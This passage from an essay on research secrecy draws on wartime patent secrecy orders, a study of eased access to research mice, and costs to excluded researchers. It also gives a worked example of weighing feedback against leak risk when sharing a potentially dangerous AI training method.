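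The wartime rules also made secrecy easier to impose than to lift. Any one of four agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree before the patent office would lift one early, which took two to six months. Officials described a "natural tendency" to be cautious and leave orders in place. One agency's records list 4,837 orders, of which only 311 are marked as lifted. Another agency reviewed the 1,700 applications it had recommended for secrecy in 1944, and nearly all of those orders were no longer in effect by September 1945. The approaching end of the war must have helped, but the contrast supports reviewing every restriction on a fixed date instead of waiting for somebody to ask.

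### What happened when access to research mice became easier

A study of laboratory mice provides evidence from a case where access restrictions were eased. The chemical company DuPont held patents on methods for engineering mice to develop cancer and for switching off particular genes in mice. Scientists who wanted to use these mice had to buy costly licences and report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements with DuPont that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association.

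*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on these mice with research on similar mice that the agreements did not cover, before and after the change. Easier access led to more follow-on research. Slides from the Collège de France show that the increase came from authors and institutions that had not used the work before, and from new topics. Both basic and applied research grew. Scientists also kept creating new kinds of mice at least as often as before, although they had less control over who used them.

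This is good evidence that small obstacles can exclude useful people, and that removing them need not discourage the original researchers. But the mice were never secret, and scientists who had read about them knew what to request, so secrecy may exclude more people than a costly licence does.

An organisation also doesn't always want more varied research. Almost everyone benefits when 20 more teams use a mouse to study different diseases, but if 20 more teams use a training method for whatever interests them, several will probably use it to build more capable systems. The study is stronger support for giving vetted alignment researchers easy access, and for allowing easy access to low-risk ideas restricted by mistake, than for publishing everything.

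### The people left out

People outside a restricted project can waste a lot of effort repeating insiders' work. For *"Open science" meets commercial realities*, McLennan and Maslen (2025) interviewed 22 people in Australian synthetic biology, including 15 scientists. The scientists shared selectively, with trusted people who were likely to return the favour. One complained that failed experiments usually stay hidden, so other people waste time repeating them.

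Keeping failures private can waste a lot of work in AI research, because most ideas fail. In Si and colleagues' experiment, carrying out one modest idea took an average of 103 hours. If 20 teams separately tried the same bad idea, the last 19 attempts would take 1,957 hours, or nearly a year of one person's work. Some repetition is useful, since the first team may have made a mistake, but few ideas need 20 attempts. An organisation could publish many of its failures without revealing its successes, leaving out any that point towards a working method or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard.

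Outsiders also choose worse projects. Suppose ten research directions look equally promising, only one will work, and insiders already know that four won't. An insider who picks at random from the other six has a 17% chance of choosing correctly, compared with 10% for an outsider, who might be a young researcher with one year of funding. People in the private networks where such knowledge circulates get better results and attract more invitations, so a small initial advantage can grow.

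Scientists who can't publish may leave, as some former Google DeepMind staff say they did, and this can defeat the purpose of the restriction. Suppose each person who leaves has a 20% chance of using a secret method in their next job. If one person who knows the method leaves each year, the yearly chance that it gets used elsewhere is 20%. If frustration with secrecy raises departures to three a year, the chance is 49%.

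Junior staff have the most reason to leave. They need a public record to get their next job and, judging from Hill and Stein's results, they lose the most when someone else publishes first. An employer can reduce the damage by letting them spend part of their time on publishable work, and by promising to confirm in writing what they contributed to a secret project. Such a letter is less useful than a well-known paper, particularly if the employer can't disclose what the project was.

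### One reader or ten

The sharing rule covers only what the author stands to gain or lose. The holder of a dangerous idea also has to count the harm a leak would do to everyone else, which can change whether to share it. Suppose the lone researcher would value one good reviewer's comments on the training method at 20 and ten reviewers' comments at 30, since the later ones would mostly repeat the first. Each reviewer is 99% likely to keep the idea secret, and a leak would do harm worth 1,000 on the same scale.

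| | Tell nobody | Tell one reviewer | Tell ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the feedback | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Expected loss from scooping | 0 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 | 0.1 × 60 = 6 |
| Result for the author | 0 | 17 | 24 |
| Expected harm from a leak | 0 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | 0.096 × 1,000 = 96 |
| Result for everyone | 0 | 7 | −72 |

The researcher would tell all ten reviewers if they considered only their own interests. If they also consider the harm to others, the best choice is to tell only one. When the risk is ordinary scooping, the main concern is who reads the idea, but for a dangerous idea the number of readers also matters.

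Telling one person is also better than telling nobody, though not by much. If a leak would do harm worth more than 1,700, silence would be better unless the researcher could find a more reliable reviewer. The choice therefore depends on the estimate of harm, which is the number the researcher knows least about. The comparison also leaves out what alignment researchers would gain from the method, which is a reason to run the checks for that benefit before choosing silence.
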